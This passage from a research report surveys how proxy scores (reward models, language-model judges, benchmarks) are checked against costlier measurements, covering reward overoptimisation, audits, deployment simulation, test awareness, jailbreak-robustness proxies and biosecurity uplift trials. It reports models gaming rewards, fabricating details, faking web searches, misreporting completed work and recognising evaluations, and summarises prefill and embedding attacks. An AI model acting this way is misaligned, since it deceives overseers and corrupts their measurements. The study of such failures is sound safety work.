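Suppose the trained model ends every answer with a list of further reading, which adds 3 to the score but lowers quality by 0.5. If the original model did this once in 10,000 responses, a validation sample of 1,000 would probably contain no examples. The average score rises by 3, and the regression predicts that quality has risen by 1.5, but quality has actually fallen by 0.5. A regression with a positive slope can never predict a decline in quality while the score is rising.

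### The founding experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Using human judges would have required a very large number of comparisons, so they instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the *gold reward*, as true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model, trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of those labels, and then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking both the proxy and gold rewards.

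The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward continued to rise. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimised model had moved from the original one with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models give every response the same probability and grows as they differ. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold reward followed

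best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. A higher β brings an earlier and lower peak. For best-of-n sampling the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. They chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

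Independent error cannot explain the decline in gold reward in these curves, because it would only make the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to score length highly. Optimisation then produces answers so long that more length no longer helps.

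Larger proxies had a lower β and a higher peak. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues did not find a simple formula for the effect of the number of labels, which a developer would need when deciding how many to buy. The size of the optimised model mattered little. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold.

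### Falling and flat gold rewards in later experiments

Many developers now train with rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model checks each response against. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they graded its answers to a separate set of 1,000 medical prompts with both the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much and whose score serves as the gold score here. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. A developer who had measured the gap early and kept subtracting 29 points from the training judge's score would have reported 43% at the end instead of about 28%. On science questions, the gold score fell more steeply, by about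 22 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues point out that a harmless, constant difference in strictness between the two judges would shift one curve up or down, but could not make the gold score fall while the other rises. This pattern could still appear if the gold judge's errors changed during training.

The gold reward sometimes levels off instead of falling. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold reward. The gold reward levelled off, probably because a penalty on the KL divergence kept the models from moving too far. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the proxy's gain had no matching gain in gold reward.

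Their experiment also shows that a validation sample can reveal little about which of a proxy's errors a model will learn to exploit. Two proxies, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, both had 79.8% accuracy on held-out comparisons. Models trained against the Qwen proxy invented details when answering 97% to 100% of questions about nonexistent studies, laws and towns. Models trained against the Llama proxy invented details much less often, but they left far more ordinary factual questions unanswered. The share rose from 10% to 67% for one model and from 21% to 98% for the other, typically because they explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it.

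A more accurate proxy can be a worse training target. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared language-model judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed validation data, but models trained for creative writing usually reached higher gold scores when trained against the verdict-only judges.

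### Random audits during training

A developer can also make some of the expensive measurements while training is under way. Wang and colleagues tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the Qwen proxy. Each run lasted 600 steps and produced about 307,000 responses. Most of them earned the proxy's score as their reward. A randomly chosen few were audited against the gold reward, and earned

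gold score − fine × (proxy score − gold score − tolerance)

The penalty applied only to the part of the gap between the two scores that exceeded the tolerance. Wang and colleagues set the tolerance so that 90% of the model's responses before reinforcement learning would have received no penalty.

They compared audit rates of 2%, 5% and 20% with fines of 50, 20 and 5, so the rate multiplied by the fine was always 1. The economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime and punishment predicts that these combinations deter equally well. The audits had made the gold reward part of the training signal, so it was no longer a neutral measure of success. Two other language models judged the outcome instead, by comparing the trained model's responses to 300 prompts with its responses before reinforcement learning.

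| Condition | Fine | Gold checks | Judged win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No audits | none | 0 | 66.6% |
| Random, 2% | 50 | 6,100 | 67.2% |
| Random, 5% | 20 | 15,400 | 70.9% |
| Random, 20% | 5 | 61,400 | 71.4% |
| Random, 5%, no fine | 0 | 15,400 | 68.0% |
| Targeted, 8.2% | 20 | 25,200 | 73.1% |
| Gold reward for every response | 0 | 307,200 | 75.7% |

Frequent mild audits did better than rare severe ones. The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Audits at 2% were barely better than none, even though they halved the share of the proxy's gain that the gold reward did not match. Part of the reason is probably that rare, large penalties make training erratic. At the 2% rate, the most extreme penalty in the training signal was almost four times as large as at 20%, so a few penalised responses dominated each update.

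Most of the improvement came from raising the audit rate from 2% to 5%. Going from 5% to 20% took four times as many gold checks and added only half a percentage point, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. More frequent audits also put more gold reward into training, which could have helped even without deterrence. Wang and colleagues ran a control for this only at the 5% rate, where audits without a fine gained 1.4 points over no audits and audits with a fine gained 4.3.

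The targeted audits checked every response that the Qwen proxy scored much higher than the Llama proxy did. The threshold would have selected 5% of responses before reinforcement learning, but the two proxies disagreed more as training went on, and the rule audited 8.2% overall. The targeted audits had the highest win rate of any partial audit, but they were about as efficient as random audits at 5%, adding 0.26 points per thousand checks compared with 0.28. There was weak evidence that training favoured responses just below the audit threshold, with an excess of 3.6 percentage points over random audits (95% interval −0.2 to 7.6).

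Random audits also help with calibration because they supply a new random sample of the current model's responses at every stage of training, which a developer could use to estimate the average gold reward. Targeted audits alone cannot do this, because they never select responses below the threshold.

If people did the checking, even the 5% audit rate would require more than 15,000 expert labels for this small model. Two cheaper remedies led to lower win rates than using no audits. A length penalty reduced the win rate to 60.4%, and using the lower of the two proxies' scores reduced it to 61.4%.

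Other changes to the reward have helped without extra gold labels. Yang and colleagues dropped a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each step, so that no single criterion was always worth exploiting. On science questions, dropping half reduced the fall in the gold score from about 22 points to 16, without lowering the peak. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained a model to do reasonably well under a range of plausible reward models instead of a single one. Its gold reward peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for a standard method.

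### Refitting the reward model

Researchers can also use the ground-truth measurements to update the proxy. Reddy and Karmakar trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs, using a simple reward model that predicted from features of the code whether a program would pass its tests. They first fitted this reward model to 1,600 programs written by the original model, then compared three versions of it. They kept the first frozen. They refitted the second every 25 steps, after running the tests on 10% of the newest programs. They refitted the third just as often, but used a language model's guesses in place of test results.

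| Source of the reward | Final proxy reward | Final reward from the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen reward model | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Refitted on a judge's guesses | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Refitted on test results | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Tests on every program | 0.46 | 0.46 |

With the frozen reward model, the true reward peaked at 0.62 and then collapsed as the model being trained learned to write tiny fragments of code. Refitting the reward model on test results achieved 86% of the final reward from testing every program, with about a tenth of the tests. Refitting on the judge's guesses worked less well, probably because they differed from the test results by 0.32 on average. These results come from single runs with a deliberately weak reward model.

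Reddy and Karmakar also hoped the checks would warn them when the gap between proxy and true reward was large. At each refit they calculated a drift statistic, the reward model's average absolute error on the newly tested programs, and predicted that it would be higher when the gap was larger. The refits repaired much of the damage, but the rank correlation between the statistic and the gap over 15 refits was only 0.06, far below the 0.5 they had specified in advance. One possible reason is that an average of absolute errors counts underrated programs as well as overrated ones, while only a surplus of overrated programs widens the gap.

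Repeated refitting has diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning implies that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the gold reward if α and β stay the same from round to round. Going from one round to two would add 0.69βd, but from three to four would add only 0.29βd.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter language model and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In each round they collected new preferences on the latest model's responses to 1,000 instructions. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, but most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The best results came from training each reward model on the labels from all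 rounds so far and restarting the language model from its original version. A language model that continued training from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a better reward model. A developer who refits late may therefore have to discard some training as well as buy new labels.

An expert's written comments can make each label more useful. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, had a stronger language model play the expert and write a detailed assessment of each response along with a score. Training Qwen3-8B to write short stories with the expert's scores as the reward took on the order of 100,000 assessments and raised the average score by 39 points out of 100. Training with an unmodified proxy achieved only 8% of this gain before overoptimisation set in. When Ye and Benton regularly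 retrained the proxy to reproduce the expert's assessments of new stories, training achieved about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer assessments, or all of it with 3 times fewer. Claude Haiku 4.5, trained to write plans for alignment experiments, reached the full gain with 10 times fewer. Proxies that learned only from the scores were exploited much sooner.

It is less clear which responses the expert should assess. In a version of the method that updated the proxy's prompt, Ye and Benton found that choosing the responses on which proxy and expert disagreed most was no better than choosing at random. Reddy and Karmakar got mixed results from labelling the programs that their verifier rated highest. In an artificial programming language, 300 such labels improved the verifier more than 3,000 labels on randomly chosen programs, but on real Python problems random choice did slightly better.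 In all three refitting studies, a program or another model supplied the gold labels, so the results do not include the cost or errors of human experts.

### Predicting the gain before training

A developer might prefer to know in advance how much optimisation a proxy can support. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, estimate this from a small set of items that several people have rated. For a KL divergence of D from the original distribution, they predict a gain in human ratings of approximately

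A√D + BD

The coefficient A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and quality, multiplied by the standard deviation of quality. B adjusts for whether the highest-scoring items are as good as the correlation implies, and a negative B means the gain is starting to level off. In the example with normal distributions, A is 1 and B is 0, so moving a distance of D = 0.1 would raise quality by about 0.32.

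Tests of the method gave more weight to high-scoring items in existing datasets, without training a model. For human ratings of news summaries, the coefficients were estimated from 30% of the items and used to predict the gain on the rest. At D = 0.1, the average gain was 0.215, and the predictions had an average error of 0.017, compared with 0.031 with A alone.

The method applies only to very gentle optimisation. Choi and colleagues checked it mainly up to D = 0.1, but choosing the better of two responses already gives a D of about 0.19, and choosing the best of 16 gives about 1.8. The unaudited Qwen model in the audit experiment ended with a D above 100.

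Choi and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a reward model's preferences, stopping while the average divergence was still small, and used a second reward model in place of human raters. The gain was 0.021, about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same divergence. The average prediction error was 0.017, only slightly better than the 0.021 error from predicting no gain.

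## Checking safety tests against deployment and human trials

The corrections described so far apply to responses, neurons and programs, which a developer can sample by the thousand. Many safety tests instead produce one score for a whole model, and the developer wants to know what that score implies about how often the model will fail with real users or how much it would help an attacker. Calibrating such a test requires models for which both the score and the real outcome are known. Few such models exist, they are not a random sample, and measuring the outcome for one model may take months and yield a single data point.

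Suppose a developer has test scores and deployment failure rates for five past models and fits a straight line through them. If the scores rose by the same amount with each release, the 95% prediction interval for the sixth model extends 4.6 standard deviations of the models' scatter around the line on each side. With hundreds of past models, it would extend about 2. Testing each model on more conversations would not narrow the interval much, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between models. The calculation also assumes that the line continues beyond the highest score so far. A correlation estimated from five models is also uncertain; if it is 0.8, its 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.99.

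### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have long faced this problem with *surrogate endpoints*, which are measurements that stand in for the outcome that matters to patients, usually because they change sooner. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and many prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave survivors either a placebo or one of two drugs that had already suppressed their irregular beats. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

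Irregular heartbeats did correlate with death, so doctors could use them to identify patients in danger. But the correlation wasn't enough to predict what would happen to a patient whose heartbeat a drug had changed, because the drugs also affected the heart in other ways.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for surrogates:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

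Once a doctor knows the surrogate's value, learning which treatment the patient received should not help predict the outcome any better. The heart drugs failed this test, because the patients who took them died more often despite having fewer irregular heartbeats.

For AI developers, replacing one model with the next is the equivalent of a treatment. Two models with the same test score should have the same expected failure rate in deployment, however they were trained. The proxy rewards in the previous section did not meet this condition, because training raised the score in ways that did not improve quality.

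It is hard to show that a surrogate meets Prentice's criterion exactly, so statisticians also compare many trials to check whether treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate have a larger effect on the outcome. Each trial contributes one data point, however many patients it had.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer can observe ordinary misbehaviour in chat after releasing a model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested whether OpenAI could have predicted it. Their method, deployment simulation, takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and an automated judge labels it. The share of replies the judge flags is the forecast for the new model. After release, the same judge labels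 real conversations with that model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use.

Judges built on GPT-5 Thinking supplied all the labels for both the simulated and the real conversations, so the production rates in this comparison are not an independent reference measurement. If a judge missed 60% of some kind of failure in both sets, the forecast could be perfect while both rates were far too low. The study tests whether old conversations represent new ones and whether the simulation behaves like the real product, but it does not test the judge. OpenAI had validated the judges separately for its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Experts would still have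 to label a random sample of production conversations to connect the forecasts to real failure rates.

Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and production rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This resembles the correlation across heart patients. Some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others in every model, so even a forecast of no change would correlate well with the results. But a release decision depends more on whether the new model is worse than the old one.

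The researchers therefore compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. One assumed that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The other used OpenAI's existing tests, which cover only disallowed content and consist of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

| Comparison | Simulation | Simpler forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of change, where a disallowed-content rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 correct | 7 of 13 correct (existing tests) |
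| Closer to GPT-5.4's rate, in categories that changed by at least 1.5 times | 8 of 11 | 3 of 11 (previous rate) |
| Closer to GPT-5.4's rate, in categories that changed less | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 (previous rate) |

The simulation was clearly better than the existing tests at predicting the direction of large changes. But on the measure that the researchers had registered in advance, it was no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor. (They improved the method after GPT-5.4's release, but before they looked at its production rates.)

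The paper lists the rates of nine kinds of disallowed content before and after three releases. Calculated from those figures, the correlation between the forecast and actual changes is about 0.6, again on a logarithmic scale. The simulation usually underestimated large increases. For example, hateful content became 3.3 times as common with GPT-5.1, but the forecast was only 1.7 times.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

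To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own production conversations. Because the model and users were the same, any difference from the production rate had to come from the simulated environment, such as the tools available to the model. These environmental differences accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that conversations from a few months earlier were fairly representative, and that much of the remaining problem is engineering the simulated environment to match production.

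Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, because their actions depend on files and online services that change. OpenAI cannot let an unreleased model act on live systems to see whether it damages them, so the researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on records of OpenAI staff using its coding agent. At first, a model asked to tell real outcomes from simulated ones mistook the simulation for the real one in only 12% of cases. After the researchers gave the simulator the original record, the code and examples of past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

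### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's production data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. Five newer models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, each wrote a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations. A judge built on GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies in 19 categories, and Sheahan and Carroll compared the results with production rates.

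About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the production rate. If a prediction from the public data was 10 failures per 100,000 replies, the production rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 110. The predictions are accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, since the rates covered four orders of magnitude, but not to show whether a new model meets a limit close to its predicted rate.

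Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five models within each category. The average rank correlation between the public and production data was 0.57. Williams and colleagues ran a similar test with three of the models. The public data correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The predictions were much worse in the six categories most tied to agentic work, such as misrepresenting what the model has completed or promising to continue in the background. Errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few extreme cases probably account for much of that figure, because the average error across all eight misalignment categories, including these six, was only 3.6-fold. The errors were probably larger because WildChat contains mostly short conversations without tools. About two thirds of the sampled conversations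 had no more than two user messages, and adding more old chats of the same kind would not fix the problem.

The researchers also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes conversations. For those eleven, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.97. But both measures are proxies, and their agreement does not show that either predicts harm. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may partly measure the general quality of a model's behaviour, such as how often it makes things up.

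### Tests that models recognise

A test score may also mislead because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues checked how easily GPT-5.2 can recognise one by showing it transcripts of its own behaviour, each in a fresh session, and asking whether they came from a test or from real use. It labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each conventional test, compared with 5.4% of production conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

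They also searched the model's written reasoning for unprompted remarks about evaluation, grading or oversight. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the test, compared with 0.018% of production conversations. It reasoned about how its work would be graded or overseen in 62% to 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% in production. In simulated deployments, all the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in production.

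These figures show that the model often recognises tests, but not how much this changes its behaviour. If the effect is large, expert labels cannot correct for it when the experts read only test transcripts. The experts would confirm that the model behaved well on the test, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity could still be excellent. The validation sample has to include real conversations, or simulated ones that the model cannot tell from real ones. Replaying old conversations cannot replace targeted tests for rare disasters, since a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million.

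### Cheap attacks as a substitute for expensive ones

The outcome is easier to measure when it can be computed. Researchers can test how well a model resists deliberate attack by running many automated searches for wordings that get around its training, but this takes a lot of computing. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) compares the results of a large set of such attacks with those of three much faster ones. The first makes the harmful request directly. The second writes the beginning of the model's answer for it. The third changes the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model rather than the prompt's wording.

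Direct requests seldom succeeded, but their success rates and those of the third attack predicted how models would fare against the full set of attacks. The rank correlation was 0.97 and the linear correlation was 0.86 (0.94 and 0.87 in another version of the paper), and the prediction took about a thousandth of the computation. A developer comparing many models could therefore use the fast attacks to choose which models to test fully.

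Estimating the actual success rate requires more than ranking the models correctly. Three models might comply with 1%, 2% and 4% of direct requests, while the full attacks succeed against them 40%, 60% and 90% of the time. The direct requests would rank the models perfectly, but only running the full attacks on some models would show how often those attacks succeed. Beyer and colleagues simulated the attackers, so their reference measurement also leaves out methods that people will invent later.

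Prentice's criterion suggests how the relation could fail for a new model. If a developer trained the model to refuse plainly worded requests, its score on direct requests would improve, but it might be as vulnerable as before to elaborate ones. Two models with the same score would then differ in robustness because they were trained differently. The developer can check for this at each important release because the full attacks are automated. Such checks are much harder when the reference measurement is a trial with people.

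### Novices at a desk and in a laboratory

For dangerous capabilities, what matters is *uplift*, how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources such as the internet. The usual proxy is a model's benchmark score when it works alone. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that models now do better than PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and answering troubleshooting questions.

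Testing people on the same kinds of questions comes one step closer to the target. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little biology experience on eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

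A large ratio can come from a low starting point. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, reports that the headline ratio comes from accuracy of about 5% without AI and 17% with it. Ten people also did all the work on six of the eight task sets, which is a small sample of novices even if they answered many questions.

Active Site, a nonprofit, ran the laboratory trial described at the start of this report, with models from the same period. It randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main outcome was completing three core tasks within eight weeks. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

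Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more of its members reached the step. After seeing the data, the researchers fitted a model that combined all five tasks. It estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a single typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the whole sequence, the same model gave an estimate of 1.32.

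The interval for a typical laboratory task ends at 2.62, and the interval for computer tasks starts at 2.63. The two studies measured different things, so the gap is not a formal test, but both gave participants several of the same models. A developer who had used the computer-task result to predict the laboratory result would probably have overestimated the effect considerably.

### What so few successes can rule out

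For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives the median forecasts of the share of participants who would complete the core tasks, and the rates Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial.

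| | Internet only | AI and internet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Assumption in the trial plan | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Four successes among 77 people are enough to reject most of these forecasts. The exact 95% interval for the AI group's true rate is about 1% to 13%, which excludes even the superforecasters' 16%. The trial is also strong evidence against a large absolute effect. By a standard calculation, AI could have lowered the completion rate by up to 10 percentage points or raised it by up to 7, while the median forecasts implied a rise of 15.

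The ratio between the two groups' success rates is much less certain. The results are consistent with AI more than doubling a novice's chance of success or cutting it to a quarter. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had. Whether such a rise would matter depends on how many people might try, which the trial cannot measure.

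Completing the laboratory tasks is also a surrogate for the chance of a real outbreak. After Parry and colleagues told forecasters the results, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what the estimate would be if 25% of the AI group in a future trial succeeded, compared with 5% of the others. The median answer was 0.7%, so the forecasters associated a fivefold effect in the laboratory with roughly double the risk.

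### Why the laboratory result may not carry over

One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work depends on manual skill that text cannot teach. If so, better models might score higher on benchmarks without adding much uplift, and the trial would remain a good guide to uplift for some time. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found evidence for another explanation. With colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

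They focused on a planning step that needed no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 of them went on to use a workable plan. Of those 29, 12 succeeded at the task. The success rate in the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). We can't know how the other 27 would have done with a correct plan.

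The models had often given wrong advice at this step. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions better, so a new trial could find more uplift. The forecasters expected little change. Their median predictions for the AI group in a repeat of the trial were 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, but they made them before this analysis appeared.

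*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Amazon researchers, shows the same kind of gap between a cheap metric and a measured effect. Before a model's release, non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks with and without its help, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions in all four areas. But the study confirmed material uplift, a significant improvement over plans written with public tools alone, only in the radiological area. A developer who relied on instruction quality would therefore have flagged three areas where the controlled comparison did not confirm uplift. The comparison graded only written plans, so it did not test whether people could carry them out.

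### Regular trials as a check on benchmarks

Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, has proposed that developers keep running benchmarks on every release while independent teams run an in-depth trial about every six months to check what the benchmark scores mean. He made the proposal in an essay for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

The proposal responds to a change in what benchmarks can show. When models knew less than experts, a low score was good evidence that they could not give expert help. Models now outscore experts on most of these tests, which removes that evidence of safety but does not show that the models are dangerous.

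Righetti argues that finding people to run more trials is harder than paying for them. The first trial took four people more than a year, although Righetti expects later ones to be quicker. It cost $1.9 million, so two a year would cost about $4 million. Two leading biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million respectively. Developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but models now overtake experts on most new benchmarks within months, which shortens the benchmarks' useful life.

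Even at this pace, the trials would yield too few data points to calibrate a benchmark the way expert labels calibrate a judge. If AI's effect on a typical task doubled from one trial to the next, and each trial estimated it as precisely as the first, the chance of detecting the increase would be only about one in three. Because most of a trial's cost is fixed, each trial could test several models, but dividing 153 people among four models would leave about 38 people and perhaps two or three successes per model. A few trials could show that a benchmark greatly overstates or understates uplift, but not provide a reliable formula for converting its scores.

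Developers also release new models faster than trials can produce results. Four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial. Righetti accepts that developers would sometimes learn about a danger after release, and considers this tolerable if they can still tighten the model's safeguards and misuse is unlikely in the meantime. The argument fails for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw them, and for risks too serious to accept for even a few months.

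Shorter trials can compare successive models directly. In November 2026, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* reported a pilot that randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot estimated the effect of replacing one model with another, which is what a benchmark would have to predict. It took a day of each person's work instead of eight weeks, but it tested only software work, where people and models can try an idea and see the result quickly.

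A trial of novices could miss a risk that already exists among experts, because someone with training needs less help to become dangerous. Righetti points out that the Active Site trial directly addressed only one threat, and that studies of expert teams will be much harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is difficult to define when the task is to design something new.

Participants may also have failed to get all the help the models could give. In the Active Site trial, 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, though images might have helped the models diagnose problems. The novices Zhang and colleagues studied often did worse than the models alone. Encouraging people to use AI more may not be enough, since in the one laboratory task where Hong and colleagues could test this, the heaviest users were not significantly more successful.

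How serious this objection is depends on what the developer wants to estimate. If the target is what ordinary novices would have achieved in mid-2025, their clumsy use of AI is part of the answer and needs no correction. But the trial probably underestimates what a determined attacker could do after months of practice, or with tools that others have built around the model. A model that recognised a benchmark and deliberately did badly would also lower the estimate. This is less likely to distort a trial in which people ask for help with their own work, because their messages look much more like ordinary use.

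## Errors in the expensive measurement itself

Every correction so far assumes the experts are right. Suppose they catch 90% of harmful responses and never call a harmless one harmful. In the running example, they would label 4.5% of responses harmful instead of 5%, and every method would converge on 4.5%. The difference estimator would subtract 3.3 points, the gap between the judge and the experts, from the judge's 7.8%. The tuned estimator starts from the experts' rate and adjusts only for chance differences between the sample and the pool. Rogan–Gladen uses error rates measured against the experts, so it estimates the share of responses the experts would call harmful.

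More labels narrow the interval but leave it centered on the wrong value. With 1,000 expert labels, the tuned estimator's 95% interval would be about 3.5% to 5.5%, and intervals computed this way would contain the true value of 5% about 84% of the time. With 10,000 labels, the interval would be about 4.2% to 4.8%, and only 17% of such intervals would contain the true value.

False alarms by the experts inflate the measured failure rate proportionally more when failures are rare. If the same experts also called 1% of harmless responses harmful, they would report a failure rate of 5.45% in the running example. If the true rate were 0.1%, they would report about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

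### Noise and disagreement among raters

Random mistakes don't cancel out in a yes-or-no failure rate. If the experts mislabelled 2% of the harmful responses and 2% of the harmless ones, they would miss 100 of the 5,000 harmful responses but wrongly label 1,900 of the 95,000 harmless ones as harmful, and the estimate would be 6.8% instead of 5%. These mistakes also make a good judge look worse than it is. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* gives an example with 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive, and reference labels that are wrong for 10% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. A classifier that detects 80% of the positives appears to detect only 50%, because half of the cases labelled positive are actually negative.

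Raters sometimes disagree because an item has more than one defensible rating, not because anyone made a mistake. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) considers such items. Most evaluations force raters to pick one answer, but they could instead let raters select every answer they find reasonable, which the paper calls a response set.

Suppose 40 of 1,000 responses are clearly harmful, and experts consider either label reasonable for another 20. If the experts must pick one label for each response, they might call 5 of those 20 harmful and report a rate of 4.5%. A different panel might call 10 of them harmful and report 5%. With response sets, in which experts select every label they consider reasonable, both panels would report that 4% of responses are clearly harmful, and up to 6% if the arguable cases are included.

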